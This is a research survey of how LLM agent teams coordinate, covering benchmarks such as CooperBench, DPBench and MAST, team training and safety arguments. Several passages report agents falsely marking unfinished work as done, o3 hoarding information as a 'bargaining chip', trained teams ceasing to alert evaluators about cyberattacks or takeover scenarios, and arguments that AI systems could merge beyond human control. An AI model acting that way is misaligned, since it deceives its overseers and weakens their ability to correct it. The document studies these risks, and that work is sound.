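Compute also covers several resources. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six that a comparison might match: reasoning tokens (the chunks of text a model produces while thinking), total tokens, money, time, number of separate attempts, and use of outside tools. Since no experiment can equalise all six, *PACE* proposes a one-sided rule. To show that teamwork helps, the solo baseline should have at least as many resources as the team, while a solo baseline with no more than the team's resources is enough to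 show that it doesn't help.

The rule helps in interpreting Kim and colleagues' results. They report matching the total budget, but according to their appendix, a single agent gets at most 10 steps, while the three workers in a centralised team get up to 45 between them (three steps each in each of five rounds). Centralised teams also had about a third as many successes per token as single agents. If the teams did use more compute, their losses on PlanCraft are more convincing, because they lost despite the advantage. Their gains on finance are less certain, because a single agent with the same resources might have narrowed the team's lead.

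*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared single agents with teams on questions that require combining several facts, and matched their limits on reasoning tokens more strictly. With 1,000 tokens, a single agent averaged 41.8% and the best type of team 38.8%. With 10,000, the averages were nearly equal, at 42.6% and 42.3%. Teams won clearly only at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning.

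Tran and Kiela explain the general pattern with a result from information theory, the data processing inequality. If Y is the right answer, C is everything the single agent can see, and M is the messages that a team produces from C, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't contain more about the answer than the material it summarises. This guarantees a single agent's advantage only if it uses all its material perfectly, and real models don't. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the context with random words, a team that worked through the question step by step beat the single agent. Very long or messy jobs could favour teams for the same reason.

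When comparing a team with a single agent, equal information matters as much as equal compute, because the choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave a hidden profile, like the one in the student president experiment, to five copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Each copy had all the facts that favoured the wrong candidate and a third of those that favoured the right one. After a debate, the team chose correctly 18% of the time. This was far better than the 1% achieved by combining the votes from 30 separate attempts by agents with the same partial views. But it was worse than guessing among the four options, and far worse than the 92.5% scored by a single agent with all the facts. All five agents mentioned all of their private facts in only 6% of cases.

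The right baseline depends on the question. Comparing a group with a single agent that has all the facts measures how much the group loses because its knowledge is divided. The collaboration tax is based on this comparison. Khatua and colleagues also use it, and found that pairs of coding agents succeeded about 30% less often than one agent building both features. But sometimes no single agent could have all the facts, for instance because the facts belong to different companies. In that case, a group that has a large collaboration tax may still do better than any available agent working alone.

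Matching compute has a similar limitation. It isolates the value of communication, but a person who launches 45 agents usually gives them more compute than one agent would have had, and the agents can work at the same time.

### What older models can't show

Most of the models in the two main studies date from 2025 or earlier, and the leading models of late 2026 are much stronger. The studies' own forecasts give reason to be careful about applying their numbers to newer models. Sun and colleagues could predict how a model's tax would vary between tasks, but not how large it would be for a model they had left out. Kim and colleagues tested their equation on GPT-5.2 and two Gemini 3 models, all newer than the ones it was fitted to. It predicted that hybrid teams would do best for all three, but centralised or decentralised teams did best, and it overestimated the single agents' scores by 16%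 to 53%.

The 45% threshold is especially easy to misuse here because it applies to a particular model on a particular task, so it can't show that teams are no longer useful for strong models in general. A stronger model will score above 45% alone on more of the old benchmarks, and by that rule teammates are less useful on them. But people then give the model harder work, on which its solo score may be below 45% again.

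The collaboration tax also has a ceiling effect, because Sun and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that one agent finds easy. GPT-5 scored 0.994 alone, which leaves a pair almost no room to do better. A tax near zero for a newer model would show that it can handle short puzzles with one partner, but would be weak evidence about how it handles a project that lasts for days or a group with hundreds of members. Anthropic came closer to those conditions in its game-building experiment, where groups of agents worked for 12 hours and both the model generation and the number of agents varied.

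## How do AI agents get in each other's way on shared work?

Comparing scores shows how much worse agents perform when they work together, but not what goes wrong between them. These problems are easiest to see in programming, because researchers can trace a failed test to a particular edit or message.

### Two agents, two features

Khatua and colleagues designed *CooperBench* to produce and record such failures. Its 652 tasks come from 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. In each task, two agents start from the same program, and each must add one feature without seeing the other's instructions. For instance, one agent must make images editable after saving, while the other must add an automatic backup to the same saving code.

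The features overlap but don't contradict each other. For each group of related features, programmers wrote a single solution that contains all of them and passes every test. The features are also small, averaging 52 changed lines. But in 77% of tasks, even the researchers' own solutions to the two features conflict if nobody adapts them to each other.

Each agent works on its own copy of the program and can take up to 100 actions. It can message its partner at any time, and the message appears in the partner's next prompt. At the end, git, the standard tool for combining code, merges the two sets of changes. If git reports a conflict, the researchers' software first tries keeping both agents' lines, then tries a small language model trained to resolve trivial clashes such as formatting. The pair succeeds only if the merged program passes the tests for both features. In the solo baseline,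 one agent builds both features.

| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 6% | 5% |

Pairs of the two strongest models succeeded on roughly a quarter of the tasks, a little over half as often as a single agent. Across all five models, pairs completed 558 tasks, 46% fewer than the 1,039 completed by solo agents. The 30% average drop given in the study's summary is the lowest of several estimates in the study. The gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty.

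In a later version of the study, presented in October 2026, Khatua and colleagues found that pairs of human developers solved nine in ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three in ten. Splitting the work therefore does not by itself make a pair fail. Lack of coding skill doesn't explain the difference either, because pairs of the best models failed about half the time even on tasks where each agent could build its own feature alone.

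Success fell further with more agents. On 46 of the tasks, it was 68.6% with two agents, 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some drop is inevitable if each extra agent adds another feature that has to work. But if each agent's part had kept the same independent chance of working as in a pair, the rates would have been about 57% with three agents and 47% with four. The actual rates were lower, so the extra agents seem to have made each other's work harder.

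At least one newer model has the same problem. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Relic* that on 47 of the tasks, a single Claude Opus 4.6 agent completed 26 and a pair completed 13. They excluded 183 of the original 652 tasks, which they judged to be broken, so scores on the remaining 469 are not comparable with those in the table above.

### What the messages achieved

Khatua and colleagues repeated the experiment without letting the agents message each other, and their success rate hardly changed. This is surprising because messages had reduced merge conflicts and taken up as much as a fifth of the agents' actions.

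A possible explanation, based on the results for GPT-5, is that the messages mostly prevented conflicts that software could repair anyway. When git merged the code by itself, 14% of the merged programs passed without messages and 20% passed with them. After the automatic clean-up, 28% passed either way.

Agents were fairly good at agreeing on where to edit. Pairs that opened with a plan had merge conflicts 29% of the time, compared with 52% for pairs that didn't. Pairs that avoided conflicts also mentioned more line numbers and file names. But agents often left out how the code should behave.

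In one failed task, two agents had to change a function that groups items, such as users by city. Agent 1 had to add a case-sensitivity setting, off by default, that decides whether "CA" and "ca" form separate groups. Agent 2 had to add a setting that reverses the order of the groups. Both settings belong in the same few lines at the top of the function. The agents exchanged ten messages totaling over 3,000 words, mostly about line numbers and who would edit what. To avoid a conflict, Agent 2 then added both settings itself and reported that case sensitivity was on by default. Agent 1 had said earlier that it should be off, but neither agent noticed the contradiction.

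This is also an example of bad task allocation. The two jobs overlapped in a few lines that one agent could easily have written, and neither was responsible for making those lines correct as a whole.

### How finished work goes missing

In another failed run, two agents were adding data types to the same file. Agent A warned B that if B also added A's type, the two versions would conflict. B replied that it would add the complete section, including A's type. B's copy of that type contained a mistake, the merge kept the faulty copy, and A's tests failed. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), Hao Zhu, one of the study's lead researchers, had expected agents that could speak English to coordinate more closely, but their fluency often hid their failures to coordinate.

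Work can also be lost, which is worse than duplicating it. In another run, A added functions to a file while B rewrote a class in the same file. B predicted that the changes would combine cleanly, and git reported no conflicts, but A's functions had disappeared. The program crashed when a test tried to use one.

Agents can also build on an outdated version of shared work. One agent renamed a function from "edit_file" to "edit_files" and made it accept several files at once. Its partner could see only the old version and kept writing code for it. The merged program then passed a list of files to a command that expected a single name.

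Agents also sometimes report work they never did. In one case, an agent promised to add two settings and later marked both as done, but the merged program contained only one. Its partner could not check the claim because it had no access to the agent's copy.

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs by hand to find the causes. They attributed 42% to wrong beliefs about the partner, where one agent had clearly explained what it was doing and the other acted as if it weren't. Broken commitments accounted for 32%. The remaining 26% came from poor messages, including unanswered questions such as "Which approach would you prefer?" Fifty runs are too few to rank the causes with much confidence, and assigning a cause takes more judgement than spotting a missing function. But wrong beliefs and broken commitments made up about three-quarters of the cases, which helps explain why a message channel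 helped so little.

Khatua and colleagues suspect that training is partly to blame. Developers train models to be wary of claims they can't verify, which makes sense when a user may be trying to mislead them, but an agent that can't see its partner's work has to take the partner's word for it. The experiment did not test this hypothesis, and the broken promises show that trusting a partner more would sometimes make things worse.

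### Why agents that reason alike get stuck

Programmers often use a lock to prevent overwriting, which allows only one agent at a time to change a file. But locks can cause a deadlock. Suppose agent A has locked one file and needs a second, while agent B has locked the second and needs the first. Neither will release its file until it has finished, so both wait forever.

The standard illustration is the dining philosophers problem, which goes back to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra in 1965:

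1. Five philosophers sit at a round table, with one fork between each pair of neighbours.
2. A philosopher needs both neighbouring forks to eat, and puts them down afterwards.
3. All five get hungry at the same moment and pick up the fork on their left.
4. Each then reaches for the fork on the right, but the neighbour on that side already has it.
5. Everyone holds one fork and waits for another, so nobody eats.

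Picking up the left fork is sensible for any one philosopher, but all five are in the same position, so the reasoning that leads one to the left fork leads the others there too. Tossing coins would work better, because five coins all land the same way only one time in 16.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *DPBench*, put five copies of a language model around such a table. At each step, an agent could take the left fork, take the right fork, put down what it held, or wait. The prompt named the problem and told the agents to avoid deadlock. When all five had to act at once without talking, these were the results:

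| Agents | Runs that deadlocked |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25% |
| Random choices | 13% |

With only 20 to 30 runs per row, the ranking of the models is uncertain, and GPT-5.2 may be no worse than chance. Still, none of the models clearly beat agents that picked their moves at random. (Whether copies of one model generally make identical choices is a broader question.)

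When the philosophers take turns, each can see what the previous one did, which removes the symmetry. GPT-5.2, Gemini, Llama and the random agents never deadlocked in this setup. Grok still failed in 25% of runs and Claude in 60%, but for a different reason. Claude's agents spent about 36% of their moves waiting, compared with 11% for Gemini's, and ran out of time. Hasan and BusiReddyGari counted these standoffs as deadlocks, although the philosophers were not blocking one another in a circle.

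Messages helped only when agents exchanged several rounds of them. Gemini agents deadlocked in 87% of runs with one round of messages before each move, in none with three rounds, and in 5% with five. After one round, each agent has heard the others' plans but still has to guess how they will react to what they heard. In further rounds, they can settle who goes first. Exchanging several rounds takes four to five times as many calls to the model, and the agents did what they had announced only 76% of the time.

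A simple rule worked just as well without any messages. The researchers numbered the philosophers and told the even ones to take the right fork first and the odd ones the left. An even and an odd neighbour then reach for the same fork, and whoever misses it waits empty-handed, leaving the other fork for someone else. Gemini's agents never deadlocked in 20 runs with this rule, and they ate more than with any other remedy at a table of five. Telling them to wait a random time before picking up a fork also prevented deadlock, but they ate less than half as much. Hasan and BusiReddyGari tested the rules and the longer conversations only on Gemini, so other models might follow them less reliably.

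Larger groups also deadlocked less often. When the number of philosophers rose from five to ten, Gemini's deadlock rate fell from 90% to 10% and Llama's from 77% to 17%. Unlike in the minimum-effort game, where one cautious player spoils the outcome for everyone, one philosopher who behaves differently can prevent a deadlock here. A larger group is more likely to include such a philosopher, but that can't fully explain the drop. If each agent independently had the same small chance of breaking the pattern, a 90% deadlock rate with five philosophers would fall only to 81% with ten.

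### A catalogue of failures

*CooperBench* and *DPBench* each isolate one kind of difficulty. To survey what goes wrong in systems that people had already built, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined more than 200 records, or traces, from seven of them. The tasks included writing software, solving maths problems and using everyday apps, and the average trace ran to over 15,000 lines. From these they developed MAST, a list of 14 types of failure in three groups:

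| Group | Types of failure |
|---|---|
| Specification issues | Disobeying the task; disobeying an assigned role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning |
| Task verification | Stopping too early; checking incompletely or not at all; checking wrongly |

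When three annotators first applied the MAST failure categories to the same traces, their agreement was only 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.88 after they rewrote, merged and split the categories, so another group using MAST should be able to label failures in much the same way.

The percentages are less reliable, because two diagrams in the same version of the study disagree. The main diagram attributes about 42% of failures to specification, 37% to misalignment and 21% to verification. The other gives 37%, 31% and 31%. In both, specification is the largest group but accounts for under half of the failures, so fixing only one group would leave most of the recorded failures in place.

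Each percentage in both sets of figures is a share of the failures found, so it doesn't show how often agents fail. The percentages also depend on which systems and tasks the researchers chose, and on the models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3. They don't measure coordination loss either, because a single agent can also repeat a step, stop too early or forget to check its answer, and MAST has no single-agent baseline to show how many of these failures would have happened anyway. A frequent failure may also matter less than a rare one, since an agent might repeat itself many times and still finish, while one withheld fact could ruin the job.

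Cemri and colleagues tried to fix ChatDev, a simulated software company, by giving its agents clearer roles and arranging them differently. These changes improved its results by as much as 15.6% but did not make it reliable.

### What rules, locks and orchestrators can fix

Locks work well against overwriting, and where several are necessary, taking them in a fixed order prevents deadlock. Agents can get much the same protection against overwriting by dividing a file into separate line ranges, as the *CooperBench* prompt told them to. Models can also restrict what their helpers do. Du and colleagues recount an incident reported by the company Prime Intellect, in which GPT-5.6 Sol found unexpected changes to shared code, suspected its subagents, and told its research advisers to read files without changing them. But a lock protects only the place where an agent is editing. It would not have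 helped with the case-sensitivity setting or the cache that kept returning an old price, because those problems came from assumptions in the code.

Rules can also cover assumptions, provided someone anticipates the problem. This is easy in the dining philosophers problem, where one rule covers every situation that can arise. A large software project keeps producing new situations, so Du and colleagues built a system called Relic, in which agents propose rules after running into trouble. Once a rule is approved, software enforces it.

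In one run, code kept breaking because agents changed interfaces that others relied on. The agents proposed a rule that any such change must be checked against the written specification and up-to-date test results. The rule came into force within 26 steps, and the agents later amended it twice. By the end of the run, the system had enforced it 211 times. The Relic team accepted 118 changes and merged 76 sets of them into the main program, while a team working on the same project without Relic accepted 168 changes but merged only two sets.

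Enforcing rules helped more than only writing them down. In a test with Claude Opus 4.6, teams with enforced rules fully met 22% of the project's groups of requirements, compared with 15% for teams that could only read the rules they had written. Rules also helped agents that hadn't written them. New agents on a new project passed 25% of the tests with no inherited rules, 35% with written rules and 41% with enforced ones, although the gain from enforcement could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 16 points.

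On the 47 *CooperBench* tasks, an ordinary pair of Opus 4.6 agents completed 13, a single agent completed 26, and a pair using Relic completed 28. The Relic pair's lead over the single agent could easily be luck, but it completed more than twice as many tasks as the ordinary pair with the same model. The interference measured in a pair that has only a message channel is therefore a poor guide to what the same agents could do with better organisation. This weakens the argument that poor coordination limits the harm a group could do, at least for groups that have tools like Relic.

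An orchestrator is useful because it can make decisions that neither worker has the authority to make. It can give the overlapping lines to one agent, choose the default setting and answer the question that a partner ignored. On the 469 tasks that Du and colleagues considered valid, the best previously released team with a lead agent completed 74%, compared with 59% for the best previously released team of equals. Relic completed 79% without a permanent leader, so a permanent leader isn't the only way to get this benefit. The comparison doesn't hold the model constant, so it is weaker evidence than the 47-task test.

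An orchestrator can still divide the work badly, and it may believe a worker's false report. Adding a reviewer helps only if the reviewer checks the work. In a 40-session study with human participants, *TeamBench* (2026) found that people paired with agents often approved work quickly.

The most direct defence against false reports and mismatched assumptions is to combine the code early and test it. An optional setting in CooperBench lets agents fetch and merge each other's code while they work, so they can check whether a partner has done what it promised. But agents have to use these tools well, and Khatua and colleagues list trouble with version control among the main reasons that pairs fail. Tests also miss any mistakes they weren't written to catch.

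Most of the remaining failures happen when no agent realises there is anything to discuss, as with the cache and the old price. Agents that write their own rules after running into trouble will have no rule for such a problem until it has happened once. Even with enforced rules, the teams in Du and colleagues' main experiment fully met only 20% of the groups of requirements, up from 14% without the rules. Some of that shortfall is due to lack of skill, since a single agent managed only 8%.

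## Do better models and team training remove the losses?

Most of the agents in these experiments worked together because they were prompted to. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (August 2025) predicted that companies would train models to divide up work and avoid interfering with each other. Users once got better answers by adding "let's think step by step" to a question, until developers trained models to reason without it. Epoch AI expected hand-written roles for agents to disappear in the same way.

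Coordination failures may be temporary, because models could coordinate better as they become more capable or as developers train them specifically for teamwork. If the failures disappear, a safety argument that relies on them will no longer hold. The collaboration tax did fall as models became more capable, but only on short puzzles with one partner.

### Eighty agents build a game

Anthropic's game-building experiment is a harder test. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to make a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the group shared a forum and a code repository. The researchers tried five Claude models and three prompts, which either told agents to form teams, listed the teams to form, or made a single agent the CEO. All the games were bad, and the choice of prompt made little difference.

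The models did differ in how they worked together, which Anthropic measured in two ways. The first was the share of pull requests that a group merged. A pull request is a proposed change to the code that takes effect only when someone merges it into the main version.

The second measure, code sharing, is how much an agent works on files that others also write. For each file, the researchers took the proportion that other agents had written, then averaged these proportions across files, giving more weight to files the agent had mostly written itself. An agent that wrote 90 lines of one 100-line file and 10 lines of another would score 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. An agent that never writes to a shared file scores 0.

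Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 did worst. In groups of 80, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a fair amount of shared work, and even it shared little code in absolute terms.

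Keeping to separate files is a reasonable strategy, similar to the one Parnas recommended to human programmers, but it doesn't prevent semantic conflicts such as the stale price. Neither measure would detect such a conflict, because both describe how the agents worked rather than how good the merged program was.

Sonnet 5's result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that capability alone brings coordination. Anthropic ranks Sonnet 5 below Opus 4.8, at least on cybersecurity tasks, yet Sonnet 5 collaborated better. Something more specific than general capability, presumably in its training, must have made the difference.

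### The fact that only one agent knows

In the same study, groups of four agents discussed two options, such as two properties to buy, and then voted. The decisive facts were split among the members, a setup called a hidden profile. Student groups failed a similar task in 1985.

In groups of Mythos 5 agents, a majority chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Four agents voting by coin toss would reach a majority for the better option 31% of the time (5 of the 16 possible outcomes), so most of these models gained little or nothing from talking.

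A model could do well here just by believing whoever disagrees with the group, which would make it easy to fool. Anthropic tested for this separately by having an agent choose between options, such as two routes, using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' fell to about 62%. Mythos 5 therefore seems better at judging whom to believe, not just more trusting. Its groups still got about one decision in seven wrong that a single informed agent would have got right.

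### Unable or unwilling?

An agent may withhold a useful fact because it fails to recognise that anyone needs it, or because it is unwilling to share it. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut built a game to distinguish between these two causes.

Ten copies of one model play a 20-round game. They start with different pieces of information, 100 in all, and a public list shows who holds what. Each agent always has two tasks, each requiring four particular pieces. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks. Sending is free, and the sender keeps its own copy. An agent earns money only for tasks it submits, so helping others earns it nothing. But all ten are instructed to maximise the group's total revenue, and sharing clearly does that.

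An agent that requests everything it needs in one round can submit its tasks in the next. Perfect play therefore completes about 200 tasks (10 agents × 2 tasks × 10 two-round cycles). A simple program that followed this strategy averaged 204.

The researchers then automated half of each exchange. When software made all the requests, agents only had to answer them, so a low score suggested unwillingness. A low score suggested inability when software answered all the requests and agents only had to ask and submit. The first three columns of figures show scores as a percentage of perfect play, and the last two show how much each of two remedies changed the ordinary score.

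| Model | Ordinary game | Requests automated | Answers automated | Change with protocol | Change with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% | +2% | +1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% | +6% | −5% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% | +25% | +20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% | +78% | +47% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 19% | 95% | +99% | +75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% | +21% | +10% |
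| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | +83% | +191% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 30% | 14% | +64% | +20% |

OpenAI's o3 was nearly perfect when it only had to ask for information, but it did very badly when it had to answer requests. About 39% of its private notes contained plans to withhold information or bargain with it, although the game had no market. One note called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, shared information readily but was bad at asking and submitting.

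The evidence that o3-mini was unwilling to cooperate is weaker. It answered 95% of requests in the ordinary game, yet its score fell from 50% to 17% when software made the requests. The large number of automatic requests may have confused it. If so, a low score in that column can reflect inability as well as unwillingness.

Both remedies were simple to implement. The protocol's three short instructions told agents to request everything they needed, send what others requested, and submit as soon as they could. It doubled GPT-5 mini's score. The bonus paid the sender $1,000 for each piece shared, compared with $10,000 for a completed task. It nearly tripled o3's score, though only to about half of what perfect play would earn.

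The study's title puts too much weight on the lack of a link between capability and cooperation. The study tested only eight models, so the true relationship could be anywhere from strongly negative to strongly positive. The models also date from 2025. The remedies are more useful for safety because they show that an operator can remove much of a group's reluctance to cooperate without switching to a better model.

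### Who gets the credit?

Developers can also change the model itself, usually with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. This is harder with a team because the agents share one score, so it is unclear which agents' choices led to it.

Suppose a team scores 0.8, but would have scored 0.6 without agent A and 0.9 without agent B. A shared reward gives both agents 0.8, even though A helped and B did harm. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) proposes crediting each agent with the difference it made, which is +0.2 for A and −0.1 for B. This requires estimating what would have happened without each agent, which takes a lot of computation when each one produces long stretches of text.

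Ben-Gal (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, studied systems that choose one agent's answer and reward only that answer. Ben-Gal proved that a shared reward still pushes training in the right direction on average, but noisily, because each agent's update also reflects its teammates' luck. A less noisy signal for agent i can be

signal = R − b

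where R is the team's reward and b is a baseline that ignores agent i's own output. Subtracting b doesn't change the average direction of training. In a test with nine agents, a signal of this type learned faster than a shared reward. Rewarding only the agent whose answer the system chose was worse in principle, because it teaches agents to take rewards from one another. The credit problem therefore makes team training slower and more expensive, but doesn't rule it out.

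### Training the boss or the whole team

Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, avoided much of the problem by training only the orchestrator. According to *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the subagents were fixed earlier versions of the model that did not learn. The orchestrator's reward had three parts:

reward = λ₁ × (launching subagents) + λ₂ × (subtasks finished) + (quality of the result)

The first part discourages the orchestrator from doing everything itself. On its own, it would also reward launching many subagents with nothing useful to do, so the second part rewards finished subtasks. Moonshot reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, leaving only the reward for the quality of the result. It also limited the time available, counting only the slowest subagent in each batch. If three subagents take 4, 5 and 12 steps, the batch counts as 12, which encourages the orchestrator to split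 the work evenly.

The trained orchestrator can direct up to 100 subagents. But in *SwarmBench* (2026), Kimi K2.5 kept the most subagents running at once and saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. There is also little public evidence on this kind of training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (May 2026), a survey, found no other industrial system whose developer had disclosed training an orchestrator this way.

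*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained the whole team. One agent acts as CEO and hires up to eight specialists, all copies of the same model. They share files and a message board, and every agent gets the same reward for the joint result. A time limit gives them a reason to work in parallel. The table compares four ways of using the trained model: one copy alone, a team with up to eight hires, one copy with as many output tokens as the team, and eight separate attempts from which a ninth copy picks the best.

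| Benchmark | One agent | Team | One agent, equal tokens | Eight separate attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-ProofBench (maths proofs) | 23.8% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 34.8% |
| JobBench (professional work) | 21.4% | 37.0% | 33.0% | 25.2% |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 19.3% | 28.0% | 20.7% | 35.8% |
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 48.3% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 49.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 27.5% | 23.5% | 29.4% | 25.5% |

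The team beat the single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks and scored an average of 3.6 points higher across all 16. Nemotron 3 Super, which NVIDIA built from the same base model without this training, lost an average of 2.7 points when it worked as a team in the same setup. Zarov and colleagues acknowledge that some of that loss may come from unfamiliar tools, but training does seem to have turned a loss into a gain.

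Where the team beat the single agent, most of the gain came from extra computing, since giving one agent the same number of tokens recovered about four-fifths of the advantage. The team's main strength was speed, as it reached similar scores in about a third of the time. On the software benchmark, a team with two hires did well (35.3%) but a team with eight hires did worse than one agent, so training did not remove the difficulty of closely connected work.

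With training, the teams also increasingly put one lead engineer in charge of the code and hired others to test and review it, much like the surgical team that Brooks admired. Coordination took 12% of working time with one specialist and 30% with eight, a 2.5-fold rise. Brooks's reasoning implies an eightfold rise if everyone talks to everyone. A strict reporting tree would give a rise of about 1.8-fold, so the trained teams were much closer to a tree.

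But better teamwork at work did not make the agents more willing to rely on one another in other settings. Zarov and colleagues also had eight agents play a stag hunt, in which hunting a stag brings the largest reward but fails unless at least six join in, while hunting a hare brings a smaller, guaranteed reward. The share choosing the stag fell from 98% early in training to 56% at the end. The agents mostly cited the risk that too few others would join, as the cautious players in the minimum-effort game did, and they mentioned self-interest no more often than before.

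More worryingly, agents became less likely to tell humans about trouble. In a simulated cyberattack, they refused throughout training to take part, but the share of runs in which any agent alerted the evaluation team fell from 77% to zero. Reporting also collapsed in a scenario about taking control from humans, while in one about a doctored safety report it fell and then largely recovered. Zarov and colleagues suspect that agents stopped reporting because training never rewarded it, though they did not test this.

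### What developers' own tests show

Anthropic has published team scores for several models on the web-search benchmark BrowseComp. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from Anthropic's system card, a document that describes a model's tests and risks. The others come from a later table, as copied in jc-aiwiki's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*.

| Model | One agent | Team | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
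| Opus 4.6 | 83.7% | 86.6% | 17% |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | 88.5% | 27% |
| Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 93.3% | 44% |

Kim and colleagues proposed a 45% threshold beyond which teams should stop helping. These results are well past it, yet the benefit has grown. However, web search is easy to divide among agents, and these comparisons don't show how much of the gain comes from extra computing.

Agents can also score well while coordinating poorly. *Beyond Task Success* tested pairs of agents in a cooking game and found that successful pairs often repeated actions or left requests unanswered. Prompting the agents to reason about what their partner knew did not reliably fix this.

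### How soon could a safety argument expire?

Failures have shrunk most on tasks where agents can avoid depending on each other, by keeping to their own files or searching separate parts of the web. The best model has also become much better at using facts that only one team member holds. Tightly connected work has improved less. Large teams still lose on coding benchmarks even after team training, and most of the newer models in the game experiment avoided shared files instead of learning to manage them.

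In under four months, agents went from abandoning most of their pull requests to merging most of them. Opus 4.6 dates from February 2026, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 is dated 28 May. The jump in the hidden-profile results would have been even harder to predict from tests of the weaker models alone, because no model scored between 36% and about 85%.

Developers also have strong commercial reasons to keep working on multi-agent systems. In May 2026, Anthropic previewed a feature that lets Claude split a large job among hundreds of subagents, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 is here with 3x cheaper fast mode*. By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 had a section on multi-agent tests, including a team version of a software benchmark.

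A measured coordination failure is therefore good evidence about the specific model, tools and instructions tested, and probably only for a few months. A developer that relies on such a failure in a safety argument should repeat the test whenever the model, tools or prompts change. It should test the group with the best protocol and organisation available.

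## Do copies of one model coordinate more easily than people?

Most of the groups in these experiments consisted of copies of one model. The copies have the same training, knowledge and habits of reasoning, whereas people on a team often want different things and have to guess how their colleagues think. Copies ought therefore to coordinate more easily than people.

Copies of one model have an advantage over people when every agent has to make the same choice, but being identical makes coordination harder when agents have to make different choices, as they do when dividing up work.

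### What shared values would save

The computer engineer Wei Dai has argued since 2008 that AI systems may find it much easier to coordinate than people do. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, considered two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each side knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of those problems but have more trouble getting staff to work for the company rather than for themselves. Two AI systems face the same choice, but Dai thought merging might suit them much better, because they could create a third system to act for both.

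*Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, a later post by Dai, describes AI systems merging by combining their utility functions, which are formulas that score how good each outcome is for an agent. The merged system might, for instance, give equal weight to both scores. Systems that can merge don't need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so people couldn't rely on those laws for protection. Merging could also put safer systems at a disadvantage, because a system that lets people shut it down can't easily merge with one that doesn't.

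Dai argued in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (June 2019) that copies of an artificial general intelligence (AGI) could coordinate without combining explicit utility functions, which today's language models don't have. Human companies stop growing at some point because the cost of coordinating staff rises faster than their number. Much of that cost comes from differences in values, since staff pursue their own interests and managers have to pay for monitoring. If every worker were a copy with the chief executive's values, Dai thinks almost all of the company's internal coordination costs would disappear, and it could grow far larger than companies do now.

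Experiments with current agents suggest that shared values would help less than that. In the collaboration-tax puzzles, the two copies had no reason to hide anything from each other, yet pairs usually did worse than a single agent. Moving facts from one agent's context to another's is hard even when no agent is selfish. Dai was writing about much more capable systems, and this difficulty shrinks in stronger models. But for current agents, the argument is much more convincing when the main obstacle is conflicting interests than when it is communication.

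### Predicting a copy

Copies may also be able to coordinate without communicating, because each can predict what the others will do from what it would do itself.

The usual example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose they get $3 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so two self-interested players both defect and get $1 each. An agent facing an exact copy of itself can reason that the copy will make the same choice, so they will get either $3 each or $1 each, and cooperating is better. Game theorists call this reasoning superrationality.

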